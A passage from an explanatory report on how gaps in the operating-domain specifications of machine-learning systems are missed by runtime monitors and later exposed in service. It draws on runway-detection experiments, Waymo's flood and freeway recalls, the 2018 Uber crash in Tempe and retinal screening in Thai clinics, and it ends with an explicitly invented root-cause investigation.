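| | 2 | 26.1 | 19.9 / 6.2 / 58.7 | 5.7 / 20.4 / 8.6 | 21.1 / 5.0 / 60.2 |
| | 3 | 29.3 | 28.1 / 1.2 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 21.3 / 9.0 | 28.4 / 0.9 / 67.2 |
| Frosted blur | 1 | 27.2 | 5.2 / 22.0 / 14.4 | 4.9 / 22.3 / 9.2 | 8.9 / 18.4 / 21.8 |
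| | 2 | 38.6 | 6.0 / 32.7 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 32.6 / 10.8 | 11.2 / 27.5 / 21.4 |
| | 3 | 40.7 | 28.4 / 12.4 / 43.3 | 8.3 / 32.4 / 10.4 | 30.6 / 10.1 / 46.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 31.9 | 31.9 / 0.0 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 28.0 / 11.4 | 31.9 / 0.0 / 67.9 |
| | 2 | 60.0 | 60.0 / 0.0 / 40.0 | 3.7 / 56.3 / 14.6 | 60.0 / 0.0 / 40.0 |
| | 3 | 81.6 | 81.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 76.9 / 8.5 | 81.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 |

In many rows, the OOD monitor has a residual hazard of zero or close to it, mostly because it rejects nearly everything. It rejected every picture in five of the 15 versions, and in the strongest fog it rejected 95 percent of them although the detector was right on 71 percent. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. It may be acceptable for a landing aid if the crew can always land without it.

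At medium strength, frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, from 20 to 39 percent. But the OOD monitor rejected only 19 percent of the blurred pictures, about the same share as of undamaged ones, and caught only 16 percent of the errors. Presumably this kind of blur leaves the four measured numbers close to their usual values. The detector depended on some property of the pictures that the monitor did not measure.

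The OOD monitor caught from 16 to 100 percent of errors, depending on which of the 15 versions it was tested on. The earlier calculation of how a rare condition can dominate the risk used c₂ for the share of errors in unlisted conditions that a fallback catches. These results show that c₂ would be hard to estimate without knowing the condition. A developer who had tested this monitor only on Gaussian noise would have thought it caught nearly all errors, and would have learned otherwise only by testing other conditions, such as frosted blur.

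The OMS monitor caught between 6 and 34 percent of the errors, and it did worst in heavy noise, where the detector failed most. At the strongest noise level, most of the images it rejected were ones the detector had got right. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the model, which means that whatever disturbs the model also disturbs the monitor. A simpler reason may also be that the monitor checks the internal values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds no runway.

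The experiment was limited to one small detector, simple monitors and synthetic pictures with artificial damage. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Whether better detectors would solve the problem

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) benchmarked more sophisticated monitors for object detectors. They trained several common detectors on either photographs of 20 everyday categories or a driving dataset, then tested them on pictures containing only other kinds of object. To build these tests, they removed by hand any pictures in older test sets that contained objects from the training categories.

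On average, the monitors identified about 14 percent of the unknown objects that resembled known ones, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs. For the driving detectors, whose test objects least resembled known ones, the figure was about 9 percent for monitors that used internal features and about 3 percent for most others. The monitors missed most unknown objects because the detector drew no box around them, leaving nothing to score. The older benchmark hid this problem because it scored only the boxes a detector had drawn. In one of its test sets, up to 59 percent of the pictures had no box and so did not affect the score.

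Many of the ignored objects would not matter to a car. Montoya and colleagues add that a lower confidence threshold in the detector would produce more boxes for the monitor to check. It would presumably also produce more false alarms. Even so, the benchmark shows that a system can score well on the usual measures and still miss most of the unknown objects in an image.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 ways of scoring how trustworthy an image classifier's output is. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at spotting errors on familiar images. For unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the type of network and on how far the images were from the training data. No one knows in advance how far an overlooked condition will be from the training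 data, so a developer cannot be sure of picking the best monitor for it.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to avoid this problem by predicting a shortlist of good scores from the geometry of the trained network's internal values, without using any unfamiliar pictures. When they transferred their method between two closely related kinds of network, it reduced the shortfall against the best possible choice by 55 to 80 percent compared with the strongest single score. On a wider range of networks, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size. Their main tests covered only the classification of small pictures, so the results may not apply to object detectors.

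### When the input does not contain the missing condition

Even ideal OOD and OMS monitors would miss some specification gaps. The take-off component receives only speed and altitude, so a 72-tonne aircraft at Mach 0.20 gives it the same input as the 50-tonne aircraft in its training data. An OOD monitor that reads this input classifies it as in-distribution. An OMS monitor can't detect the difference either, since the same input produces the same internal values and output.

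However sophisticated it is, a monitor that sees only the component's input must accept the output for both aircraft or reject it for both, because the input is the same. The output is right for the lighter aircraft and wrong for the heavier one, so either verdict is wrong for one of them. The monitor needs more information to distinguish the two cases. An ODD monitor could check the weight if the ODD listed it. A monitor that tracked the whole take-off run might detect that the aircraft was accelerating too slowly for its engine power.

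A camera image contains far more information than two numbers, so a wet lens at least leaves traces that a monitor could detect. For a vision component, detection therefore depends on whether anyone has built a monitor sensitive to the right trace.

### Specifying a monitor in practice

Engineers also have to decide what a monitor should check and how strictly, and many find this difficult. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners for 60 to 90 minutes each. Heyn and Knauss had also worked on the 2022 interviews about ODDs. Eight of the new interviewees worked in companies that make cars, automated driving systems, telecommunication networks, industrial cameras and software for small devices. The other two were academic researchers with industry experience. The team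 sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups:

- lack of explainability of the model's decisions
- missing conditions for runtime checks
- missing guidelines for selecting data
- the overhead of monitoring
- an unclear design domain
- unsuitable safety standards

All of these groups except the unclear design domain include problems with monitors. An unclear domain still affects monitors indirectly, because developers choose training data for that domain and then fit monitors to the data.

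A basic problem is that nobody has a failure model for a learned component. In ordinary software, engineers can describe how a fault in one part spreads to others and place a check along the way. Four interviewees said they could see only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes because a supplier refused to disclose the details. A company in that position cannot build a monitor like Dario and colleagues' box monitor, which needs values from inside the network.

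Five interviewees also found it hard to define the measures and thresholds for a runtime check, such as how high a confidence score must be before the system may rely on a detection. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating confidence scores to actual performance before using them in a monitor. However, developers can establish this relation only for conditions in which they have tested the model, so a threshold that works well in sunshine may be wrong for a condition they overlooked.

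Interviewees also worried about computing power, since a car's computer has little to spare and a slow monitor could delay the whole system. This may be less of a problem now. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that most of the methods it tested for checking individual images took at most a few milliseconds per image, though possibly with some loss of accuracy. A car's processor may be slower, and it also has to run other tasks.

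Another complaint was that monitors discard correct detections. One interviewee agreed that a "second opinion" was good for safety but said it reduced the performance of the whole system. The runway experiment indicates how large this loss can be. It ranged from 7 percent of all pictures with the OMS monitor alone to 31 percent with all three monitors.

The interviewees complained about how safety standards lead companies to divide responsibility between the model and its monitor. ISO 26262 gives guidance on random hardware faults but none on probabilistic software errors, so companies often make no safety claim for the model and rely on a conventional monitor instead. They then have to show that the model cannot interfere with the monitor, for example through shared memory. Interviewee B, who develops sensor and perception functions, objected to shifting responsibility for safety from the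 model to the monitor: "It should be the combination of the two that makes up safety."

The study is small, and the companies proposed the candidates for interview. It shows what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how often monitors fail in service. But the runway results support the interviewee's objection, because the three monitors together missed about half of the errors. If a detector is wrong on 20 percent of pictures and the system is allowed to act on a wrong result only once in 100,000 pictures, a monitor that is the only safeguard can miss at most one error in 20,000.

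Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor. They expect this to allow lighter, less restrictive monitors, but note that it may create new requirements for the training data. Developers would have to derive those data requirements from the operating conditions in which the model must be reliable on its own, so an incomplete ODD would mislead them there as well.

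## How the gaps come to light in deployed systems

When reviews, tests and monitors are all based on the same incomplete specification, people usually discover what it omits only once the system is in service. They can find out in several ways.

Monitor alarms are the earliest sign of a gap and come before any harm, but often only the company that runs the system sees them. One alarm means little, since the detector had been right about most of the ordinary runway pictures that the monitors rejected. A hundred alarms on the same stretch of road within an hour are a much better clue, provided somebody groups alarms by place and time. Fallback stops are more visible to the public, since a car that stops in a junction holds up everyone behind it. Near misses can easily go unrecorded, because a passenger, a test driver or a program has to recognise them. A crash can bring in investigators, who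 obtain records that outsiders would not otherwise see. Passengers, police officers and residents also complain about behaviour that the company may not have counted as a problem.

### Why a large fleet meets what testing missed

Suppose a car meets some unlisted condition once in 100,000 trips, and its developers make 50,000 test trips. If every trip carries the same independent chance, the tests miss the condition altogether with probability

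(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.61.

The developers would need about 300,000 test trips for a 95 percent chance of encountering the condition at least once. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides "over half a million trips every week", according to a company statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026). A fleet making that many trips would encounter the condition about five times a week. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

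| How often a trip meets the condition | Chance that 50,000 test trips all miss it | Encounters in a fleet making 500,000 trips a week |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 | 0.7% | 50 a week |
| Once in 100,000 | 61% | 5 a week |
| Once in 1 million | 95% | 1 every 2 weeks |
| Once in 10 million | 99.5% | 1 every 20 weeks |

An encounter exposes a gap only if something goes wrong and somebody notices. Suppose the system makes an error in one of every ten encounters with the once-in-100,000 condition, and one error in 20 has an effect that someone reports. On average, the fleet then makes an error every two weeks, but someone reports one only every 40 weeks, so the fleet will typically have made about 20 errors by the time of the first report.

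The calculation also assumes that trips are independent and that test trips resemble trips in service. Floods violate both assumptions. A fleet can drive through dry months without meeting one, and then many cars can meet the same storm in one morning. Expanding into new cities also changes the odds of meeting a flood. Waymo opened in San Antonio, Texas, in late February 2026, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), and floodwater carried off one of its cars there less than two months later.

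### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the incident in a filing to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Next Web reported that the water swept the car into a creek. The filing does not name the city, but Waymo told reporters that the recall followed severe weather in San Antonio. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* dates the incident to 21 April, a day later than the filing.

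Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive on the day of the incident, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. A gap in shared software affects every car that runs it. The shared software also meant that Waymo could apply the new restrictions to the whole fleet within hours.

According to the filing, on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable. The car's sensing had therefore worked, at least in part, but the required response was missing. Neither a better flood detector nor an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have been enough on its own, because the software already had a warning and drove on at a lower speed.

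Waymo's filing establishes that the response to the detected water was wrong, but Waymo left the field for the cause blank. Waymo may never have specified that a car on a faster road must stop for such water, which would be an insufficiency of specification in ISO's terms. Or it may have had a rule that required more certainty about the water than the detector could provide. Waymo called the water "potentially" untraversable, which is consistent with this second explanation, and a learned component's uncertain estimate would then have contributed to the failure. The filing therefore does not establish whether any learned component was at fault.

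A rule to stop for all water would also stop cars at harmless puddles, because the surface does not show how deep the water is. In early May, a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane got through easily. A car needs a way to tell a puddle from a flood, and a safe action for when it cannot.

As an interim remedy, Waymo changed what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation", which is close to an ODD. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude additional conditions with a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. The approved scope had therefore been too wide for safe operation, which is a specification gap of the range-too-wide kind. In the earlier formula for the failure rate in service, this remedy reduces the share of trips that meet the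 dangerous condition but doesn't change the failure rate once a car meets the flooded road.

### What happened after the interim remedy

To keep cars away from floods, Waymo has to predict where floods will be. On 20 May more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta, much of it during the afternoon rush hour. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before any flash-flood advisory, and that official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. A rule based on weather would not keep a car away from that kind of flood, because it uses weather as a proxy for water on the road.

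Accounts of the Atlanta incident differ on the most important point, whether the car drove into the floodwater. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Waymo said that an empty car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reported that the car drove into the flooded road and got stuck. Stopping at the edge would have been at least partly the right response, but if the car drove in, the April failure may have happened again despite the restrictions. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Waymo later said that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed.

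A passenger in the same storm told the newspaper that her taxi first got stuck in a flooded church car park when it tried to pull over for safety. Pulling over is a sensible fallback only if the roadside is safer than the road, which may not be the case in a flood.

Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio stayed closed. Service in San Antonio resumed in September after software changes that, according to CultureMap San Antonio, made Waymo's alerts react faster to changing weather and improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and adjust their route. Waymo opened the service to all riders there in October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Better detection helps if the April car could not identify with confidence what it had detected. If the car had no instruction to stop, the change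 in how cars adjust their route matters more, but the public descriptions of that change are too short to judge it.

In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. The press reports on the September changes do not call them the final remedy, and it is unclear whether Waymo has filed the amended report.

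On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and at least five Waymo cars came to a standstill, according to the city's mayor. A Waymo spokesperson said in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) that the company had monitored the storm for hours and had already reduced its fleet. One passenger's car stopped in a flooded junction, and it was half an hour before remote staff moved it into the right-hand lane. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described another car as disabled. The reports do not make clear how many cars their software stopped and how many the water immobilised. A stop by the software would mean that the cars now had the response missing in April, though in a form that blocked traffic.

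Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no date for the restart. Seven months after the San Antonio incident, the company's main protection against a forecast flood was still to keep its cars off the road. That is safe and probably the right choice for now, but a storm that passes without incidents while the cars are off the road is no evidence that they can handle flooding.

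### When many cars stop at once

San Francisco had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut left Waymo cars blocking intersections and the company paused its service. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) and Infobae mention the episode only briefly and do not explain why the cars stopped or whether a learned component contributed.

A power outage can put many cars into the same unusual situation at once. One car that stops on a quiet street to wait for help may be harmless, but dozens stopping in one district obstruct traffic and may all need help from the same remote staff. A test with a single car at a dark traffic light would not reveal this problem, so the operational design domain for a fleet may need to specify how many of its cars can be in difficulty at the same time.

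### Complaints and near misses on freeways

People outside the company can also expose a gap before anyone is hurt. In May 2026 a passenger posted on X that a Waymo car had gone through cones in a freeway construction zone, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reproduced the post, which is a single frightened passenger's account. Waymo did not explain what had happened, but it stopped using freeways while it integrated "recent technical learnings" into its software.

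Waymo then issued a recall. It described the risk as a greater potential for collisions when a car drives at speed through a construction zone, in the 2 July version of its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It again left the cause blank. At the end of July, Waymo announced a return to the freeways after updates to routing and what it called "advanced scene recognition".

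In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped operating on freeways nationwide and filed a recall for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. Near misses and the state's ban were enough to prompt the recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

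The second freeway recall does not prove that the summer update failed, because the update may have fixed the situations Waymo knew about but not similar ones, such as a closed lane with a different arrangement of cones or signs. A developer who repairs each reported case can keep encountering new ones for a long time, because "construction zone" covers so many different scenes. NHTSA is asking a related question about an earlier update that was supposed to stop Waymo cars from passing stopped school buses.

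Another recall Waymo filed the same day involved a more unusual condition. A car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, the officer was then temporarily obstructed, and a collision occurred. An ODD might well list officers directing traffic, but few people would think to add that an officer might become obstructed partway through.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

Omitting even a common condition can be deadly. People cross streets away from crosswalks every day, and an Uber test car killed a woman who was doing so.

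At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck a 49-year-old woman walking her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental automated driving system fitted by Uber was controlling the car. The road was dry and had working street lights. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

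In the fatal Uber crash, radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact despite the darkness, but the system classified her as a vehicle, as Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation. Over the next few seconds, the system's label for her changed several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The system used an object's class to estimate its probable path and intention, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it treated her as travelling in the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

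Each change of label also erased the system's record of her movement. A program needs at least two positions of the same object to work out its direction. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, the system did not connect one classification with the next and restarted its tracking each time. It therefore failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the lane, it planned to swerve around her as if she were stationary.

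Investigators traced part of the problem to the system's inability to classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB, quoted by Streetsblog USA (2019). The designers had assumed a relation between two parameters, pedestrians and crosswalks, that does not hold on real streets. Uber's test cars had probably passed many people crossing away from crosswalks, but most such encounters end harmlessly and do not expose the assumption.

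The human fallback also failed. The operator in the driver's seat was there to supervise the system but had been looking at her phone, and investigators identified her inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

It is less certain how much a learned component was to blame. A learned classifier could easily have produced the unstable labels, but engineers seem to have programmed the system to discard an object's history whenever its label changed and to expect pedestrians only near crosswalks. If the system had kept the history, it might have detected that the pedestrian was moving towards its lane even while it classified her as a bicycle. A better classifier would have helped only if it could label her a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

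Uber later changed the system extensively, so the crash is weak evidence about current automated cars. It is still useful because the detailed public record lets outsiders trace an error from sensor to label to predicted path. No comparable record is public for the flooded road.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

When a self-driving car stops in a junction, people notice within minutes, but when screening software misses an eye disease, the patient goes home and it may be years before anyone notices. A gap in a medical system's operating-domain specification can therefore stay hidden even after a great many uses.

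Google's field research in Thailand was an early attempt to study how such software works outside the laboratory. Thailand then had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes, which can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but only some 200 retinal specialists. A program that graded eye photographs on the spot could therefore speed up referrals. Under the existing procedure, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist, and nurses differed in how well they could judge the photographs.

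For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics. They found that social and environmental factors affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. A specification written only in terms of eyes and diseases would therefore omit relevant conditions, such as where the photographs are taken and who takes them. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* argued for studying how clinics deliver care, because software can unintentionally hinder a diagnosis.

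Interviews and observation help find these gaps because nurses can describe problems that no monitor records. These methods cannot show how often the model gave a wrong diagnosis, and they do not establish that the model itself was defective. A sound model can perform badly on a poor photograph, which a better camera or a different room may fix.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later trial, measured the software's accuracy, which the field study could not. It followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave results immediately, and retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. Judged against expert graders, the software was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease. Second readings by specialists can reveal errors that no patient or nurse would report, but they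 take up much of the time that the software was meant to save.

In the trial, 2,412 patients (31.5 percent) received a referral, for reasons that included eye disease, poor vision and photographs that could not be graded. Referring a patient because of an ungradable photograph is the clinical equivalent of a fallback stop. It protects the patient from an unreliable result, but it may send a healthy person to a scarce specialist. A clinic that counted only total referrals could not tell whether a rise came from more illness or from a dirty camera producing more ungradable photographs.

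## Tracing a failure to its cause

A rise in ungradable photographs could come from a dirty camera, a room that is too bright or a change in the patients, and each needs a different fix. Investigators therefore look for the root cause, the earliest fault whose correction would have prevented the failure. This is hard for a learned component because faults in the ODD, the data, the sensors and the surrounding software can all produce the same wrong output.

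### Six explanations for one missed pedestrian

Suppose a car's camera system misses a pedestrian crossing the road in low sun. The table gives six possible explanations, with the records and tests engineers would need to tell them apart. Log replay runs recorded sensor data through the same software version again. A changed-condition simulation recreates the scene and alters one condition at a time.

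| Explanation | In the low-sun example | Records needed | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car left its ODD and nobody noticed | The ODD excludes sun shining straight into the camera, but the system stayed on | The ODD in force; time, position and heading; the ODD monitor's output | Calculate where the sun was and compare it with the written limit |
| The ODD should have treated the condition differently | The ODD allows "daylight" and ignores the sun's height | The ODD and the reasons for its limits | Vary only the sun in simulation and see whether errors pile up where the ODD draws no line |
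| The ODD lists the condition, but the data lack it | The ODD names low sun, but hardly any training pictures show it | The exact training set, with the time and place of each picture | Search the training data, then retrain with the condition added |
| The model errs despite adequate data | The training set has thousands of such pictures | The training set, settings and random seeds | The search finds plenty of examples, and adding more changes little |
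| The sensor is faulty | A scratched lens spreads the glare | Raw pictures, maintenance records, pictures from other cars | Compare the same scene through a healthy camera |
| Later software mishandles a correct output | The detector marks the pedestrian, but the tracking software discards the box | The time-stamped output of every stage | Replay the log stage by stage |

Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a scratch on the lens may do no harm until the sun shines into it. A shortage of training data can also result from a gap in the ODD. If the ODD ignores the sun's height, the developers probably never set out to collect low-sun pictures. The training data would show the same shortage if the ODD had required those pictures and the developers had failed to collect them, so only the written ODD distinguishes the two cases.

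Companies sometimes give public explanations that leave the cause of a failure open. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times in the spring of 2026. The stated reason, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, is that the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the zone. Failing to recognise a zone is a perception problem, whereas a car that recognises the zone and still enters it has a problem in a later stage of the software. The incidents may have had different causes, which would make the "and/or" accurate, since six happened in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May.

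Engineers can list possible causes before anything fails. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted a method from the chemical industry in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Experts using this method combine guide words, such as "no" or "part of", with each function to imagine how it could go wrong. The researchers applied it to an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock, and separately examined the whole system, the model's development and the model's internal layers. At system level, an erratic path could result from lost or corrupted camera data. Poor accuracy could result from wrong labels, missing data or incomplete data during development.

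An investigator could work backwards through such an analysis. However, the development steps in the group's example begin with data collection, so an incomplete ODD would appear only as incomplete data. A team using the method could add defining the ODD as an earlier step. The guide word "part of" would suit that step, because Qi and colleagues use it at this level for incomplete definitions.

### Working through the case

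This case and its numbers are invented. At 7:40 on an October morning, a test car is driving east at 50 km/h. A pedestrian in a dark coat steps into the road 60 metres ahead. The car does not slow down, and after three seconds the safety driver brakes and stops in time. The camera took 30 pictures in those three seconds, and the detector marked the pedestrian in four of them.

The engineers begin with log replay. They run the 30 pictures through the same software and get the same four detections, so the failure is repeatable. They then draw the 26 missing boxes by hand and feed the completed sequence to the downstream software, which now plans to brake in time. The downstream software therefore works when it receives correct boxes. If it had still failed to brake, the car would have had at least two faults, and a better detector alone would not have helped.

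Once the software in a replay plans to brake earlier than the real car did, the recorded pictures no longer show what the camera would have seen. The engineers need a simulator to find out what happens after that.

The investigators test for a sensor fault by driving the same stretch on the next clear morning with the original camera and a new one side by side. Images from both cameras show the same glare, and the detector misses a dummy in a dark coat about as often with either, so a scratched or dirty lens is unlikely to be the cause.

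Next, they calculate the sun's position from the time, place and heading. The sun was 6 degrees above the horizon and almost straight ahead. The ODD requires "daylight" but has no entry for the height of the sun, so the car was inside its written ODD and the ODD monitor detected no violation.

The engineers then recreate the scene in a simulator and vary the sun and the coat. They render each combination 500 times with small changes in the pedestrian's position and posture.

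| Share of pedestrians missed | Dark coat | Light coat |
|---|---|---|
| Sun high or behind the car | 2% | 1% |
| Sun low and ahead | 61% | 9% |

Low sun is clearly part of the triggering condition, but most of the misses happen only when the person is also wearing a dark coat. An engineer who varied only the coat in ordinary light would have found almost no effect. The result also depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces glare, so the engineers should check a sample of its images against real pictures.

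A hasty investigation could go wrong at the search of the training data if the engineers count only the pictures with the sun low and ahead. Nobody labelled the pictures by the height of the sun, but the engineers can calculate it from the time, place and heading in the files. Of 200,000 training pictures, 6,000 have the sun low and ahead, but only 45 of those show a pedestrian in dark clothes, which is probably too few to teach the detector much about this combination.

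The evidence now suggests that the failure started in the ODD. The entry read "daylight", the data requirements used the same wording, and nobody asked for pictures of pedestrians in low sun. The entry is the root cause if listing low sun there would have led the team to collect those pictures. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the team might still have filled its low-sun quota with pictures of empty roads.

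### Why a successful retraining does not prove the cause

To finish the investigation, the engineers add 2,000 pictures of dark-clothed pedestrians in low sun and retrain the detector. On a separate test set, the share of such pedestrians it misses falls from 61 to 8 percent. This drop alone does not show that the lack of these pictures caused the failure, because retraining changed several things at once. The new training set had more pedestrians, more dark clothes and more low sun, and training may have started from different random values. Control runs can separate these effects, as in this invented comparison.

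| Training set | Dark-clothed pedestrians missed in low sun |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| Original, five runs with new random seeds | 54–66% |
| Original plus 2,000 dark-clothed pedestrians in ordinary light | 30% |
| Original plus 2,000 dark-clothed pedestrians in low sun | 8% |

The miss rate fell by 53 percentage points in total, but pictures taken in ordinary light would have lowered it by 31 points. Much of the problem was therefore a general shortage of pictures of dark-clothed pedestrians. A team that ran only the last test would have added an entry for low sun to the ODD and overlooked the clothing, which may also matter at night or in tunnels.

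A short calculation shows how little the successful retraining proves without controls. Suppose the engineers consider two explanations equally likely at first, a shortage of low-sun pictures and a shortage of dark-clothed pedestrians. Suppose also that adding the new pictures would cure the fault with a probability of 0.9 under the low-sun explanation and 0.7 under the clothing explanation. After a successful retraining, the probability of the low-sun explanation is

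0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

The success raised the probability only from 50 to 56 percent, because the same pictures would probably have helped under either explanation. The run with pictures taken in ordinary light is much more informative, since it should help a great deal if clothing is the cause and very little if low sun is.

Retraining can also compensate for a fault elsewhere in the system. If a broken washer leaves the lens smeared, developers can train the detector on smeared pictures until it performs well on them. But the washer is still broken, and the lens may soon get dirtier than it was in any of the new training pictures.

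A failed retraining doesn't identify the cause either. The new pictures may have been too few or badly labelled, or glare may have driven the pixels around the pedestrian to their maximum value. In that case, the picture contains no trace of her, so more training won't help and the car needs another sensor or a stricter ODD.

Even after a correct diagnosis, the failure can recur if engineers fix only the data. If the ODD still requires only "daylight", the test set need not include examples with low sun, so a later version of the detector could lose the improvement without failing any test.

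### What gets in the way

The engineers in the invented example had every record they needed, which is unusual. One obstacle to tracing a failure is that learned components lack a failure model, a complaint practitioners made in the 2023 interviews on runtime monitors. A broken valve often bears marks that show how it failed, but a network that misses a pedestrian produces no error message, whether the cause is a scratched lens or too few training images.

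Supplier secrecy rules out some tests. A carmaker that buys a sealed detector can replay logs and vary the sun in a simulator, but it cannot search the supplier's training data or retrain the model. It can establish that low sun and dark clothes trigger the error, but not whether the training data included such images. If there were none, the obvious request is for more data, but if there were plenty, the carmaker would do better to narrow the ODD or add a sensor.

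In operation there is also no correct answer to compare the output with. The log records that the detector marked nobody, but a person has to look at the picture afterwards and decide whether somebody was there. Later pictures sometimes help, because a pedestrian who is plainly visible at 15 metres was almost certainly present a second earlier, when the detector missed her. This does not work for someone the detector never finds.

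Finally, engineers can investigate only what the car has stored. Cameras produce more data than a fleet can easily keep, so a developer may save full recordings only around triggers such as hard braking or a collision. If the pedestrian in low sun steps back onto the kerb and the car drives past, neither trigger fires and the full recording is lost. The archive then mostly contains the kinds of failure that the developer foresaw when choosing the triggers. Recordings from random moments avoid this bias, but very few will contain a rare failure.

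### Grouping failures to find a shared cause

A system could have missed one pedestrian for many reasons, but a hundred missed pedestrians may have something visible in common. A developer with thousands of failures cannot study each one, so researchers have looked for ways to sort them automatically.

Fahmy and colleagues published an early method, HUDD, in 2021. It starts with pictures that a network is known to get wrong. For each picture, a program works backwards through the network to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the output, producing a heatmap of the network's internal activity. The program then groups pictures with similar heatmaps, assuming that similar activity suggests a similar cause of error. An engineer looks at some pictures from each group, tries to name what they share, and can use the groups to select new pictures for retraining.

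Unlike searching by label, grouping does not require anyone to think of low sun beforehand. If glare disturbs the network in a characteristic way, the low-sun pictures should end up together even though no label mentions the sun. Grouping is therefore one of the few diagnostic methods that can suggest a parameter missing from the ODD. This version needs access to the network's internals, however, so a carmaker with a sealed detector could not use it.

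A group of failures only suggests a possible cause. Suppose that 34 of the 40 pictures in one group, or 85 percent, show low sun. That figure has to be compared with the pictures the detector handled correctly, which the program never grouped. If low sun appears in 3 percent of the correctly handled pedestrian pictures, it is a strong candidate for the cause. If it appears in 80 percent of them because the cars drive mainly at rush hour, the 85 percent mostly reflects when the cars were on the road.

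The engineer may also pick the wrong shared feature as the cause. Low sun, commuters, dark coats and wet leaves tend to occur together on October mornings, so the engineer cannot tell from the grouped pictures which of them caused the network to fail. Simulating the scene with one condition changed can separate them. Sorting pictures also cannot reveal a cause that leaves no trace in them, such as a fault in the software that receives the detector's bounding boxes.

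### Waymo and the school buses

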